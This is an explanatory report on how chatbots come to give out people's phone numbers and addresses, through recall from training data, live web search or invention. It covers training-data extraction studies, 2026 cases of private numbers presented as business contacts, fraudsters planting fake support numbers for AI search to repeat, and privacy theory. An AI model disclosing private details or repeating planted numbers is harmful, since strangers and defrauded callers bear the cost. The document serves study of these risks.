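# How language models should handle personal contact details absorbed from public web pages

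## How contact details get from web pages into a model's answers

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, writes by repeatedly predicting the next short piece of text. Companies and research groups train these models on very large collections of writing, much of it copied from public web pages. Those pages contain people's phone numbers, email addresses and postal addresses, and chatbots occasionally repeat one in an answer. Developers can try to prevent this by cleaning the data before training, altering the model afterwards, or having the chatbot decline to answer.

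### Which details, and where they are

This report covers contact details that reach a particular person, such as the direct line of someone in a company's accounts department, but not the company's switchboard number. Very few are secret. A university lists a lecturer's email address on a staff page so that students can write. Someone selling a bicycle posts a mobile number in a forum thread and forgets about it. Property registers and company filings contain home addresses, and people-search sites compile such records into profiles that anyone can look up by name. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026) describes how printed phone books once did much the same for whole cities, which people considered normal.

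Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) ran pattern-matching software over the Pile, an open collection of 383 billion tokens (word fragments) used to train several research models, and checked a sample of the hits by hand. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, they estimate that the Pile contains 12.6 million email addresses and about 278,000 US and Canadian phone numbers, excluding those with the +1 prefix. The software had flagged nearly 1.3 million strings as phone numbers, so almost four in five of those hits were something else, such as a ten-digit constant in a computer program. The software did not search for postal addresses.

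### One invented phone number, step by step

Take an invented person, Tilda Brackenmoor, who works in the planning office of an invented county. Her direct line is 555-0142.

The process starts with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it reaches. For a county employee, it might save the county's staff page, a conference programme that lists her as a speaker, and a forum thread in which a neighbour passed on her number. All three go into an archive with billions of other pages.

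Engineers then clean the archive by stripping out the page code, discarding pages that look like junk and removing duplicates. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) used such a collection, filtered from the public archive Common Crawl and already deduplicated, for *Hubble*, a set of open models built for research on memorization. These steps can all leave a phone number in place. Deduplication will delete a second copy of the staff page, but it will keep the programme and the forum thread because the text around the number differs. Some developers also look for personal information. Subramani and colleagues avoided the open collection Dolma for their tests because its makers had filtered and masked such details.

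Next, software cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Brackenmoor's number might become "555", "-", "014" and "2".

In training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure compares this forecast with the real next token and adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so as to reduce the loss. For a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ the loss is

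−[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)].

If the model gives "014" a probability of one in a thousand after "Tilda Brackenmoor, Planning, 555-", that token adds 6.9 to the loss (in natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.9, it would add 0.1. Grammar and general knowledge don't help predict arbitrary digits, so the model can reduce the loss there only by encoding the digits themselves. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that the ideal solution to this training task would be to memorize what follows every opening in the data. Real models fall far short of that because the data are so vast.

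Months later, a user asks how to reach Tilda Brackenmoor at the planning office. The model generates its answer one token at a time. If training has given each of the four tokens in her phone number a probability of 0.9 when the model reaches it, the model produces the whole number about 66 percent of the time. If each probability is 0.3, it does so less than 1 percent of the time. Many experiments use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The model then produces the number every time, as long as the correct token is the most probable at each step, even by a small margin.

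In this field, memorization means a model's ability to reproduce a specific string because the string was in its training data. Extraction means getting memorized text out of a model by querying it.

### Why a rare string can come back

Models are more likely to reproduce training text word for word when the text is repeated, the model is larger or the prompt is longer. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, gave GPT-Neo models the openings of passages from the Pile and measured how often the models reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. They deliberately over-sampled repeated passages, so the differences between results are more informative than the percentages themselves. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages reproduced by 19 percentage points. The share also rose steadily with the logarithm of the number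 of copies. The largest model reproduced 33 percent of the passages with a 50-token prompt and 65 percent with a 450-token prompt. To test whether larger models were simply better at guessing, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, an older OpenAI model with different training data. It completed about 6 percent, against 40 percent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

Whether a model memorizes a detail depends on how often it is repeated relative to the rest of the training data. Wei and colleagues planted made-up biographies in their training text, some once and others up to 256 times. For the same number of copies, a model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than one trained on 100 billion. Memorization also depended on timing. The finished model did not retain text planted only in the first quarter of training, but it retained more when the copies were all in the last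 quarter than when they were spread throughout.

Strings that seem to occur only once in the training data are often repeated within a single document. In the GPT-2 study, Carlini and colleagues extracted random-looking strings that each appeared in only one training document, but between 10 and 311 times within it. Training went over the data about twelve times, so the model processed even the rarest of these strings about 120 times. Carlini (2020), in *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models*, says that most of the personal details found in only one document were also repeated inside it.

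*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) explains that a search for exact copies gives only a minimum count, because a reprint with different punctuation is a different sequence of tokens. An exact search for "555-0142", for example, misses "555 0142" and "555.0142", which are the same phone number.

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, examined rare passages that an open model, Pythia-6.9B, appeared to have memorized. Just over half were templates, and the prompt usually supplied the part that varied. A fifth were variants of more common text, and the rest followed patterns that a model can continue without having memorized the passage. The researchers then inserted new passages into the training data exactly once. When recall peaked, soon after the exposure, the model could reproduce about 12 tokens of ordinary text, or 5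 if the words were shuffled. They conclude that memorization from a single exposure is probably an illusion.

This is convincing for whole paragraphs but less so for a phone number, which may be only four or five tokens long, although the trace in the experiment also faded with further training. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) goes further and argues that word-for-word repetition of training data is overrated as a threat, especially for data that appeared fewer than four times. But people often repeat contact details in email signatures, page footers and directories that copy one another, and the owner of a number has no say in how many copies there are. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reports that a passage's overlap with other training text also affects how a model learns it.

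### Recall, live search and invention

Brackenmoor's number reached the user by recall, meaning the model produced the digits from its weights. The two other routes are live search and invention. In a live search, the chatbot's software queries the web during the conversation and adds the text of the pages it fetches to the model's input. The model then copies the number from that text, even if the page was published that same day. In invention, the model makes up digits that fit the format.

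It is not unusual for a model to invent contact details, because it is trained to continue text and will write something that looks like a phone number where one belongs. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) observes that a model continuing a sentence that calls for an email address almost always writes something that looks like one, whether or not the address exists. A made-up phone number can still belong to a real person.

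Numbers that a model recalls, finds by search or invents all look the same on the screen. A link to a source shows that a search took place, and a user can open the page to check whether the number is there. If it isn't, the model may have recalled or invented it. Accuracy doesn't reveal the source either. A correct number may come from recall or search, while a wrong one may be invented, recalled with a wrong digit, or copied faithfully from a page that had it wrong. The address and phone number in the Gizmodo story were both out of date, which would fit either an old training collection or a neglected people-search page. *El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that a Spanish engineer whose number Gemini and ChatGPT kept giving out as that of various businesses came to doubt that the models were inventing it, but a person in that position can do little more than suspect.

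The developer can trace a contact detail further than outsiders can, because it can log which pages the software fetched and search its own training data. Outsiders can search the training data only if it is public. Carlini and colleagues had to send the text they extracted from GPT-2 to OpenAI to confirm that it was in the training data.

### Three tests and a definition

To study recall by itself, researchers query a model that has no access to the web.

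In a verbatim completion test, researchers give the model the text that preceded a detail in its training data and check whether it produces the detail. For Brackenmoor, the text would be the staff page up to the point where her number starts. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, calls a string that passes this test "discoverably memorized". The test finds more memorized strings than other tests do, but it is very unlike ordinary use, because anyone who has the page up to that point can normally read the next line.

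An association test supplies only a person's name or similar facts. Such a prompt is much closer to what a curious stranger would type, but it succeeds less often. With 16 copies of a planted biography in its training data, Wei and colleagues' larger model recovered a missing fact with nearly perfect accuracy when the prompt contained the rest of the biography. Accuracy dropped sharply when the prompt contained only the name.

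In free generation, researchers ask the model for contact details without naming anyone, or just let it write, and then search the output. *On the Privacy of LLMs* describes 5,000 runs of the open model GPT-J-6B with a prompt that named no one. On average, the output contained 374 different email addresses that the researchers could match to the Enron emails in the model's training data. Without this matching, addresses the model had invented would be counted as leaks.

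A model can also pass the first two tests by guessing well. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, therefore measure cue overlap, the share of the target string that already appears in the prompt. Their basic formula divides the length of the longest run of characters common to prompt and target by the length of the target. If the staff page lists a fax number, 555-0143, just before Brackenmoor's line, then the prompt already contains six of her seven digits and the cue overlap is 0.86. Getting the last digit right is then almost no evidence that the model memorized her number.

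The most common definition of memorization for rare strings comes from the GPT-2 study. A string is *k*-eidetic memorized if some prompt makes the model produce it and it appears in at most *k* training documents. Memorization is more worrying when *k* is small, because people expect a model to reproduce a famous licence text, but not a phone number from two web pages. The definition counts documents and ignores repeats within them, so a number printed 300 times on one page has a *k* of 1, even though the model is trained on all 300 copies.

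The label alone can therefore make a result look more alarming than it is. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) used 1,000 passages from an extraction contest, each of which occurs once in the Pile. They recovered the exact continuation of about half from a GPT-Neo model. Huang and colleagues' templates and near-copies probably explain part of this result.

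### The GPT-2 study

Research on extracting personal details from large language models largely goes back to a 2020 study by Carlini and colleagues. They chose GPT-2 because both the model and the web pages behind it were public. OpenAI had collected the pages by following links from the discussion site Reddit, and had 40 gigabytes of text after cleaning.

The researchers had GPT-2 write 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each, some from no prompt and some from a few words of unrelated web text. They then looked for samples to which GPT-2 assigned unusually high probability. Repetitive text also scores high, so most of their measures compared GPT-2's score with a second score, such as one based on a smaller model or a file-compression program. Text that is much more probable under GPT-2 than the second score would suggest is a good candidate for memorization. The researchers picked 1,800 candidates,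 searched for them on the web and checked the matches against the training data with OpenAI's help. They found that 604 of the 1,800 were memorized.

Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) report in *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* that about 13 percent of the 604 memorized passages contained names or contact information, including those of companies. In the study's own breakdown, contact information alone, including Twitter handles, accounts for 32 of the 604, or about 5 percent. In the best-known case, GPT-2 produced a person's work address, email address, phone number and fax number after being given a short snippet of web text. A web search found those details on only six professional pages. The person agreed to appear in the paper in redacted form.

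GPT-2 reproduced some text that was no longer on the web, so taking a page down does not remove its contents from a model already trained on it. Few of the passages it reproduced were easy to elicit again. Of the 273 that came from prompts of web text, none reappeared reliably with the same short prompt, but nearly all did when the model received everything that preceded them in the original sample.

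The study is old, and its numbers are not rates for today's chatbots. The 604 come from candidates that the researchers had selected because they looked memorized. GPT-2 went over a small collection of text about twelve times, whereas Meta's Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens. GPT-2 also only continued text, had no web search, and had not been trained to refuse. Wallace and colleagues answered the question in their title with "Most likely not."

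### Where the remedies act

Scrubbing software deletes or masks contact details during the cleaning stage, before training. The model is then trained on a version of the staff page with a placeholder instead of Brackenmoor's number. This works only if the software recognises the number, and it can't remove details from models that have already been trained.

Unlearning happens after a model is trained. Exact unlearning means retraining the model from scratch without the data in question. Approximate unlearning changes the existing weights so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on the data.

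Developers train the chatbot to decline requests for contact details, but the details may well remain in its weights. An output filter is separate software that blocks or masks contact details in the finished text.

Scrubbing and unlearning only address what a model recalls from training. A chatbot whose model never trained on Brackenmoor's number can still fetch the staff page and copy the number from it. A refusal or a filter can stop that too, but the county published the number there so that residents could call the planning office, and withholding it from them is over-refusal.

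## Reports from people whose numbers chatbots gave out

In 2026 several people reported that chatbots had given their phone numbers to strangers. Most of the strangers were customers of a business who called or wrote because a chatbot had presented a private number as the business's contact. Much of what is known comes from *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers*, an article by Eileen Guo in MIT Technology Review of 13 May 2026, and from a report in the Spanish newspaper El País that November.

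### Three cases from May 2026

In one of Guo's cases, Google's chatbot Gemini gave out an Israeli engineer's number as the customer service line for a payment app. The engineer had posted the number online once, in 2015.

Gemini may have memorized the 2015 post, found it by live search, or invented a number that happened to be the engineer's. Many people have posted their number somewhere in the past decade, so an old post would turn up for plenty of people whose number a chatbot had produced by chance. Models are poor at retaining strings they have seen only once, so recall from one post would be surprising, although other sites may have copied it. Wherever the number came from, Gemini was wrong to link it to the payment app. People who call a payment company often have a problem with their money, and they may start by giving their account details to whoever picks up.

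In the second case, the answer was correct. A doctoral student at the University of Washington had shared a phone number for a workshop, and Gemini returned it to a colleague. It is practically impossible that Gemini made up the right number, since a single area code contains millions, so it must have either recalled the number or found it through live search. Live search seems more likely, because a detail shared for one workshop probably appears on few pages, but only a record of what Gemini fetched would settle it. The harm was that a number meant for the people at one event had become available to others. In a notice with the same title as Guo's article, the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab (2026) describes the article as coverage of its ongoing research into how people can use chatbots to find personal information. The case may therefore have come to light only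 because people there were studying such disclosures.

The third case is an unverified account from a Reddit user, quoted in The Independent article *‘AI gave me your number’* (Cuthbertson, 2026). The user wrote that for more than a month, strangers looking for a lawyer, a product designer or a locksmith had been calling and saying they got the number from "Google's AI". The user also reported sending Google a legal removal request and getting no reply while the calls continued. Google told the newspaper that it has safeguards to keep personal content out of its AI search features, and that it reviews all removal requests and acts when it can confirm that the content appeared and broke its policies.

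A person in this position may struggle to provide that confirmation, because the answers appeared on other people's screens and a chatbot may word its next answer differently. The callers' description also doesn't show how the number reached them. "Google's AI" could mean Gemini or the AI Overviews that Google places above its search results, and an overview might have copied a faulty business listing. Cuthbertson suggests that the system used the number as a placeholder whenever it needed a contact for some service. That would explain why the callers wanted such different things, but nobody outside Google can check it.

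### The Spanish engineer

Pérez Colomé published the fullest account in El País on 20 November 2026, about a 39-year-old engineer in Spain. In August, eight days after ordering from an online pharmacy, a woman messaged him on WhatsApp to demand a refund. When he explained that he was a private individual, she apologised and sent a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models, gave his number as the pharmacy's WhatsApp contact.

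Another woman then asked him for prices for a gynaecological laser treatment. Her message showed her name and profile photo, and he blocked her. A man who wanted a used mountain bike sent his height and budget. Callers asked about an order of mangoes in Toledo and where to take a car for cleaning. The engineer counted at least eight such calls and messages between August and October. When he could identify the source, it was nearly always Gemini Flash. The exception was a Russian man looking for work as a cook, who got the number from ChatGPT. It had listed the number as a restaurant's, next to text in Cyrillic.

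The engineer was repeatedly interrupted and, according to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number*, worried about who might get his number next. The people who contacted him were also harmed. One told a stranger about a medical problem because she believed she was writing to a clinic.

Google told El País that the cause might be a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. The term covers both made-up digits and a real number that the model recalls and attaches to the wrong business, so it doesn't establish how the chatbot came to give out the number.

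The engineer has had the number since 2021 and suspects that a company used it before him. In *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular*, Elia (2026) reports the views of two researchers consulted by El País. Linda Petrini, who works on AI safety, thinks the chatbots may be picking up a number that appears next to businesses on some web pages. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, thinks a model could produce the number without any such record, because models generate some combinations of digits more often than others.

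Neither explanation covers everything. An ordinary Google search for the number found nothing, which is evidence against live search, although a page may have disappeared since the summer or may show the number with different spacing. An old listing could explain one wrong business but hardly a pharmacy, a clinic, a bicycle shop and a restaurant, so even if the models recalled the digits, they made up most of the connections. Two companies' models gave the same number, which is evidence against pure invention and suggests a shared source, such as an old directory in both sets of training data. But there is only one ChatGPT case, and both models might be prone to inventing a number with a simple pattern.

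Rueda (2026), in *Cuando la IA da tu número de teléfono a desconocidos*, is more confident, and describes how a model learns a number that appeared near a word such as "pharmacy" and later uses it to fill a gap. This is a reasonable explanation of how such an error could happen, but nobody has produced a page where the number appears near such a word.

### The chance that an invented number belongs to somebody

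If a chatbot invents a phone number that belongs to nobody, it does no harm to a third party. Official figures give a rough idea of how often an invented number does belong to someone.

CNMC (2025), Spain's competition and telecoms regulator, counted 62.81 million mobile lines in September 2025. Spanish mobile numbers have nine digits and start with 6 or 7, which allows 200 million combinations. If each line has one number, the chance that a random combination is in use is

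62.81 million ÷ 200 million ≈ 0.31, or 31 percent.

This estimate is low because most Spanish mobile numbers start with 6, and a model that imitates the numbers in its training data will usually invent numbers that start with 6 too. If every line in the country started with 6, the chance would be 62.81 million ÷ 100 million, or 63 percent. The chance for a typical invented number lies between these two estimates.

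The range is wider in the United States. A phone number there has ten digits, and neither the area code nor the three digits after it can start with 0 or 1. That allows 800 × 800 × 10,000 = 6.4 billion combinations. *Voice Telephone Services*, a report by the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), counts 473 million landline, internet and mobile phone connections in June 2025, equal to about 7 percent of those combinations. But many of the combinations have area codes that don't exist, and a model trained on millions of real numbers is likely to pick a real area code. The FCC's *Numbering Resource Utilization in the United States* reports that customers had 53.1 percent of numbers at the end of 2024. That percentage appears to refer to the blocks of numbers that phone companies hold, so it applies to a model that copies the start of a real number and makes up the rest.

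A realistic invented number therefore has a good chance of reaching someone, though in both countries the number may belong to a company. Keeping every phone number out of the training data would not remove this risk if the model still wrote numbers in the right format.

Invented numbers are far less likely to reach the same person repeatedly. Suppose chatbots invented ten million Spanish mobile numbers between August and October, all starting with 6 and otherwise random. The chance that any line in the country would come up eight times or more is about 1 in 70,000. If the engineer's eight contacts all came from invented numbers, the models must produce certain digits far more often than others, as Hernández-Orallo suggests. Otherwise, at least one chatbot got the number from an existing source.

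### Fake service numbers planted for chatbots to find

In other reports, it is much clearer where the number came from. Fraudsters publish fake customer service numbers on web pages, a chatbot or search summary repeats them, and customers call the fraudsters. These numbers are not contact details in the sense used here, because they don't reach a private person. They still show that live search can produce a wrong number without any error in the model's memory.

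Aurascape, a company that sells AI security products, described such a campaign in December 2025. When its researchers asked an AI assistant for the reservations number of the airline Emirates, the assistant gave them a fraudulent call centre's number and labelled it official. A question about booking a British Airways flight produced the same number. The fraudsters had put it in files on hacked government and university websites, in YouTube descriptions and in Yelp reviews, often as short questions and answers that are easy to copy. Aurascape's lead researcher, Qi Deng, said the model was not hallucinating a random number. Cuthbertson writes that the planted numbers reach chatbots through crawlers that gather training data, but Aurascape attributes the problem to live search. In several of its tests, the chatbot gave the right number but drew on pages that contained fake ones.

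Other firms have found the same technique elsewhere. CYJAX's *Engine Fault* counts more than 154 web addresses posing as support pages for 14 airlines, with plain text that search engines can read easily. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* describes an AI Overview that recommended a fake Apple Pay support number, taken from documents on 14 websites that hackers had probably broken into. Graphika had followed the number through nearly identical frauds since at least November 2016, well before chatbots were in wide use. Search summaries now mix the fake number with genuine advice, so a reader may not notice that it comes from somewhere other than the company.

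Financial harm is better documented for scam numbers than for private ones. TechSpot's *New scam uses Google AI search results to trick travelers* describes a man who called a number that an AI Overview had presented as customer service for the cruise line Royal Caribbean and gave his card details. Fraudulent charges appeared within 24 hours. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), an entry in its database of AI incidents, also lists financial losses and unauthorised charges.

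It is harder to say how common this is. In a survey by the phone company Virgin Media O2, 13 percent of Britons said that a search engine or AI tool had shown them a fake customer service number, and another 22 percent weren't sure whether a number they had found was genuine. This implies millions of cases, which Cuthbertson attributes to AI tools, but the question also covered ordinary search results and relied on people recognising a fake.

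For *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive put 178 questions about companies' phone numbers to seven AI products, which gave a number 91 percent of the time. When a product cited a page, the number was on that page in 93 percent of checks, but only 64 percent of the numbers matched the company's own customer service page. The title counts the other 36 percent as incorrect, which overstates the error rate because many companies have several working lines. Still, the two results together suggest that when a chatbot with web search gives a wrong number for a well-known company, it has usually copied it from a web page. Nearly three in five of the cited sources were third-party sites, where numbers can be out of date or planted.

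The result may not apply to the people who called the Spanish engineer. Dozens of pages list a large bank's phone number, but a small online pharmacy may not publish one at all, and a model with no number to copy is more likely to make one up. In Rueda's article, Petrini says that Meta's WhatsApp assistant has also given out a private individual's number in place of a company's.

### What the complaints can and cannot measure

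The only count of complaints over time comes from DeleteMe, a company that people pay to remove their details from people-search sites. Guo reports that, by DeleteMe's count, complaints about chatbots and personal information rose 400 percent in seven months to a few thousand, which implies a starting count of several hundred.

DeleteMe benefits if people worry about chatbots giving out their numbers, and it chose which figures to release. Even if its count is exact, it covers complaints rather than confirmed disclosures. The count would rise if chatbots gave out more numbers, but also if more people used chatbots, DeleteMe gained customers, or news coverage led people to blame AI for unwanted calls. Nobody can turn it into a rate without knowing how many customers DeleteMe has or how many questions people put to chatbots. ClearNym, another removal service, told The Independent that the problem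 would probably get worse as developers train models on more data. ClearNym has the same commercial interest and gave the newspaper no measurements.

The individual reports are better evidence that harm occurs and of what it looks like. The Spanish case includes a screenshot and a series of messages from people who had no reason to invent them. But eight calls to one man are very little evidence of how often Gemini gives out private numbers, and in most of these cases it is still unknown how the chatbot came to give out the number.

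The reports also over-represent cases in which a chatbot gave out the wrong person's number, because the resulting confusion alerts that person. The engineer found out because confused customers wrote to him and one sent a screenshot. When a chatbot gives out the correct number or home address, there is no such confusion. The doctoral student learned of it because the person asking was a colleague, but a stalker who got the same answer would have no reason to mention it.

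## Arguments and surveys on when repeating a public phone number does harm

A chatbot that correctly gives a phone number from a public web page reveals no secret, and many people would say it does no harm either. If they are right, developers have little reason to accept the drawbacks of scrubbing, unlearning or refusal.

### The case that no harm is done

Someone, often the owner, chose to put the phone number on a public page, and a chatbot that repeats it adds nothing to what strangers could already read. People lived comfortably with much more exposure when phone books were printed. Gizmodo's journalist points out that attitudes have since reversed, and people who post intimate moments on Instagram now guard their phone numbers. If the sense of violation is that recent, perhaps developers shouldn't build their systems around it.

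The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2004) made a similar argument about court files in its comments on Florida court records. It started from the premise that people should have the same access to a file online as at the courthouse. It argued that journalists who can read filings at any hour write more accurate stories, which makes courts more accountable. On this view, whether a fact is public doesn't depend on how easy it is to reach.

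Search engines strengthen the argument that a chatbot does little harm by repeating a public phone number. If a user can type in a name and read the number in the first result, a chatbot's refusal protects nobody. A chatbot is responsible only for the unwelcome calls that would not have happened without it. In *Dear Chatbots*, an article for the US privacy group EPIC, Sherman (2026) wants chatbots to stop giving out home addresses, but he concedes that a violent person could also use a search engine to find the sites that sell them.

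The comparison with search engines is a good argument when a single search would find the details. The phone book is a weaker precedent. Each book covered one area, so a caller had to know roughly where the person lived. Many phone companies left out subscribers who asked to be unlisted, and a new edition regularly replaced the old one. A chatbot user needs only a name, and the answer may come from a page that is fifteen years old.

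Anyone who argues that disclosing a number is harmless because a search engine would find it should also accept that withholding it is nearly harmless. If the user could have found the number in ten seconds, a refusal delays the user by about ten seconds.

### Public facts that are hard to find

Many public details take more than one search to find. Lawyers use the term "practical obscurity" for the way this difficulty protects such details. The best-known ruling on it is from the US Supreme Court in 1989.

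The case began in 1978, when the Reporters Committee and a CBS reporter asked the FBI for the criminal records of four brothers whose company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The arrests and convictions in such records were already public at the county level, but collecting them could mean visiting several courthouses and sheriffs' offices, while the FBI had compiled them on a computer. The FBI released the records of the brothers who had died but withheld the surviving brother's, and the Court sided with the FBI. The U.S. Department of Justice's *FOIA Update* quotes the Court's finding that "a strong privacy interest inheres in the nondisclosure of compiled computerized information".

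The ruling has little legal bearing on chatbots. It interprets an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, which governs what federal agencies must release, and it doesn't stop a newspaper or a software company from compiling the same facts. But the observation that effort works as a filter carries over. Suppose a thousand people are angry about a planning decision and would like to ring the official at home. Perhaps five will do it if finding the number takes an afternoon, and perhaps three hundred if it takes ten seconds, even though the number is equally public in both cases. These figures are made up, but it is hard to doubt that more people would call if the number were easier to find.

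Obscurity gives less protection against a determined person, who will spend an afternoon searching. It has also been shrinking for years for reasons unrelated to chatbots. *Brokering Safety*, an article in the California Law Review, explains that tracking a person down once meant hiring a private investigator or obtaining a court order. Data brokers, companies that compile and sell personal information, now sell detailed reports for as little as a few dollars. Sherman compares such a report with a paper record in a filing cabinet. A stranger who wants the paper record has to know roughly where the person lives, visit a government building and perhaps wait, while getting the report requires only a name and perhaps an approximate age.

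Press groups dislike the 1989 ruling. In *Out of sight, out of bounds* (2009), the Reporters Committee complains that lower courts have applied it too broadly. One appeals court refused to give a man information he had already obtained through an earlier request, reasoning that it had since become obscure. A New York court relied on the ruling against a county that had issued press releases naming people arrested for drunk driving. In *Relativity*, an opinion piece for Courthouse News Service, Girdner (2025) calls practical obscurity an "ideology" that arose in reaction to open digital courts.

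These complaints are stronger for arrest records than for phone numbers, because arrest records can show the public how the police behave, while a private citizen's mobile number reveals nothing about the government. But one of the critics' points does apply to chatbots. *Privacy and Court Records* argues that judges must weigh privacy against access case by case rather than close off whole categories of information. A chatbot that refused to give out any phone number would close off a whole category, including hospitals' numbers.

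### Scattered, old and wrong details

Combining facts can do harm even when each one is easy to find. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, retells an example from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest at a party mentions that the first person whose confession he heard had committed murder. Another guest says he was the first person to confess to the priest. Anyone who hears both remarks can identify the murderer, though neither remark is enough on its own.

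The same can happen to Tilda Brackenmoor, the invented planning officer. The county's staff page gives her name and job. The property register lists her home under her name, as it does for other owners. A local newspaper reports that she recommended rejecting a housing scheme. If a model combines these facts in an answer, an angry developer learns where the official who opposed the scheme lives. He could have worked this out himself only if he had thought of the property register, but a chatbot that searches the web may give him the address after one question.

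Data brokers already do much of this combining, using property deeds, voter rolls and marriage licences, and a chatbot can copy the result. Writers at the technology site Futurism asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, for people's home addresses. Sherman reports that Grok's answers cited a data broker as the source of at least some of the addresses. This is no objection to repeating a number that already appears beside its owner's name on an easily found page, because the chatbot has nothing to combine in that case.

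The "already public" argument also depends on the published detail being correct. The outdated number that ChatGPT gave Gizmodo's journalist seems to have come from a PDF of a records request he had sent to a federal agency in 2016. Phone companies reassign old numbers, so anyone who called it might reach someone who never published their number. When he asked for another number in California, ChatGPT gave him the number of a different man with the same name.

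The argument fails completely for people in that position. They did not choose to be listed as the journalist, just as the Spanish engineer did not choose to be listed as a pharmacy. The harmful part of the answer in the engineer's case was the link to the pharmacy, which may not have been public.

### Contextual integrity

Someone might still object when a chatbot gives a stranger a number that is correct, current and easy to find. Contextual integrity is the leading attempt to explain why that objection can be reasonable. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, proposed that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. In her 2019 article she describes each flow by five parameters:

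- the subject, the person whom the information is about;
- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the type of information;
- the transmission principle, the condition on which the information passes from sender to recipient, such as consent, confidence, payment or a legal duty.

Suppose someone posts a mobile number in a forum thread to sell a bicycle. The seller is both subject and sender, and the recipients are forum members who might buy. The unwritten condition is that they use the number only to ask about the bicycle while it is for sale. Years later, a chatbot gives the number to someone who typed in the seller's name. The subject and the type of information are the same, but the sender and the recipient are different and the condition is gone. Someone who sorts facts only into public and private would see no change. Much the same happened with the workshop number that Gemini gave to a colleague.

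Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favour of the settled norm, then compares the old and new flows of information by the interests of the people affected, by ethical and political values, and by the purposes of the setting. Her main example of a purpose is health care, which confidentiality serves because patients who fear that their records will leak may lie to their doctors or stay away. By the same reasoning, people who expect their numbers to turn up in chatbots will stop posting them in forums, which will make it harder to sell a bicycle there. A new flow can also be better than the old one. A clinic wants patients to have its number, and someone who can't find their way around its website may get the number faster from a chatbot.

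Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, apply the theory to training data and write that "publicly accessible does not mean public-intended". The person who posted a detail may not be its owner, as with leaked emails or doxing (publishing someone's details to expose them to harassment). People also make posts public by accident, or delete them after a model has trained on them. The paper also uses an example from the GPT-2 study, in which a developer had made a name, address and phone number public in a well-defined setting, as contact information on the code-sharing site GitHub.

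Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that its writers explicitly meant for fully public use. Their account of the problem is more convincing than this solution. Web pages rarely state how public their writers meant them to be, and Brown and colleagues admit that it is hard to separate such text from the rest. They also point out that a phone number is sensitive if it belongs to a private person and harmless if it belongs to a company, but the two look alike to a program.

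The researchers also observed that people keep confidences by judging whom to tell, not by forgetting what they know. In 2022 the researchers thought language models couldn't make such judgements, and several benchmarks built on contextual integrity now measure how well models make them. If a model can do this reliably, it makes more sense to decide whether to share a number when someone asks for it than to delete every number beforehand.

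Critics say that contextual integrity can justify almost anything. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, explains that an analyst who faces a new technology first looks for a similar older setting and borrows its norms. The choice of setting may then decide the outcome. A chatbot may give out any listed number if it is compared to a phone book, but if it is compared to a receptionist, it should give the office line and withhold a colleague's mobile number. Diamantis expects judges who applied the theory to favour companies over time, because companies can afford to argue such points repeatedly.

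That is a serious objection to using contextual integrity as a legal standard. It matters less to developers who use the five parameters as a checklist, because it at least helps them see what has changed. Developers have a different problem, because a chatbot usually can't tell who is asking or why. Nissenbaum has come to think that the theory may need another parameter for how the recipient will use the information. For phone numbers, this parameter would often be the most important, and it is also the easiest for a user to lie about.

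### What surveys can settle

If contextual integrity describes how people think, their view of a disclosure should depend on who passes the information to whom, even when the information is public. Kirsten Martin and Nissenbaum tested this with a factorial vignette survey of attitudes to public records, in a paper whose abstract The Living Library reprints. Respondents in such a survey rate many short scenarios whose details the researchers vary systematically to estimate how much each detail matters. In this survey, the recipient might be a bank, an employer or a friend, and the information came from the person concerned, the government or a data broker. All of the information was of a kind that US public records often contain, such as marital status, voter registration and property ownership.

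According to Nissenbaum, this study and a similar one showed that people consider all five parameters when they judge a flow of information. That is evidence that people still care who passes a fact on after it becomes public. Of the categories the abstract lists, property ownership is the closest to contact details, because a property record normally includes an address.

Gilbert, Vitak and Shilton, in *Measuring Americans’ Comfort With Research Uses of Their Social Media Data*, also found that US Facebook users' comfort with researchers using their data depended on the researchers' field, the type of content, the purpose and whether the users knew about the collection.

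People still want some personal information to stay public, though. Munson et al., in *Sunlight or sunburn*, surveyed 134 adults in the Pacific Northwest by mail about online records of property sales and political donations. Fifty-three percent wanted property records to stay as they were, and 57 percent wanted donations to remain fully accessible. Many of the others wanted some details removed, such as names from property records. Only about 2 percent wanted more online access, and about 1 percent wanted none. With 134 respondents, the margin of error is 8 or 9 points even if the sample was random, so the true share could be below half in both cases.

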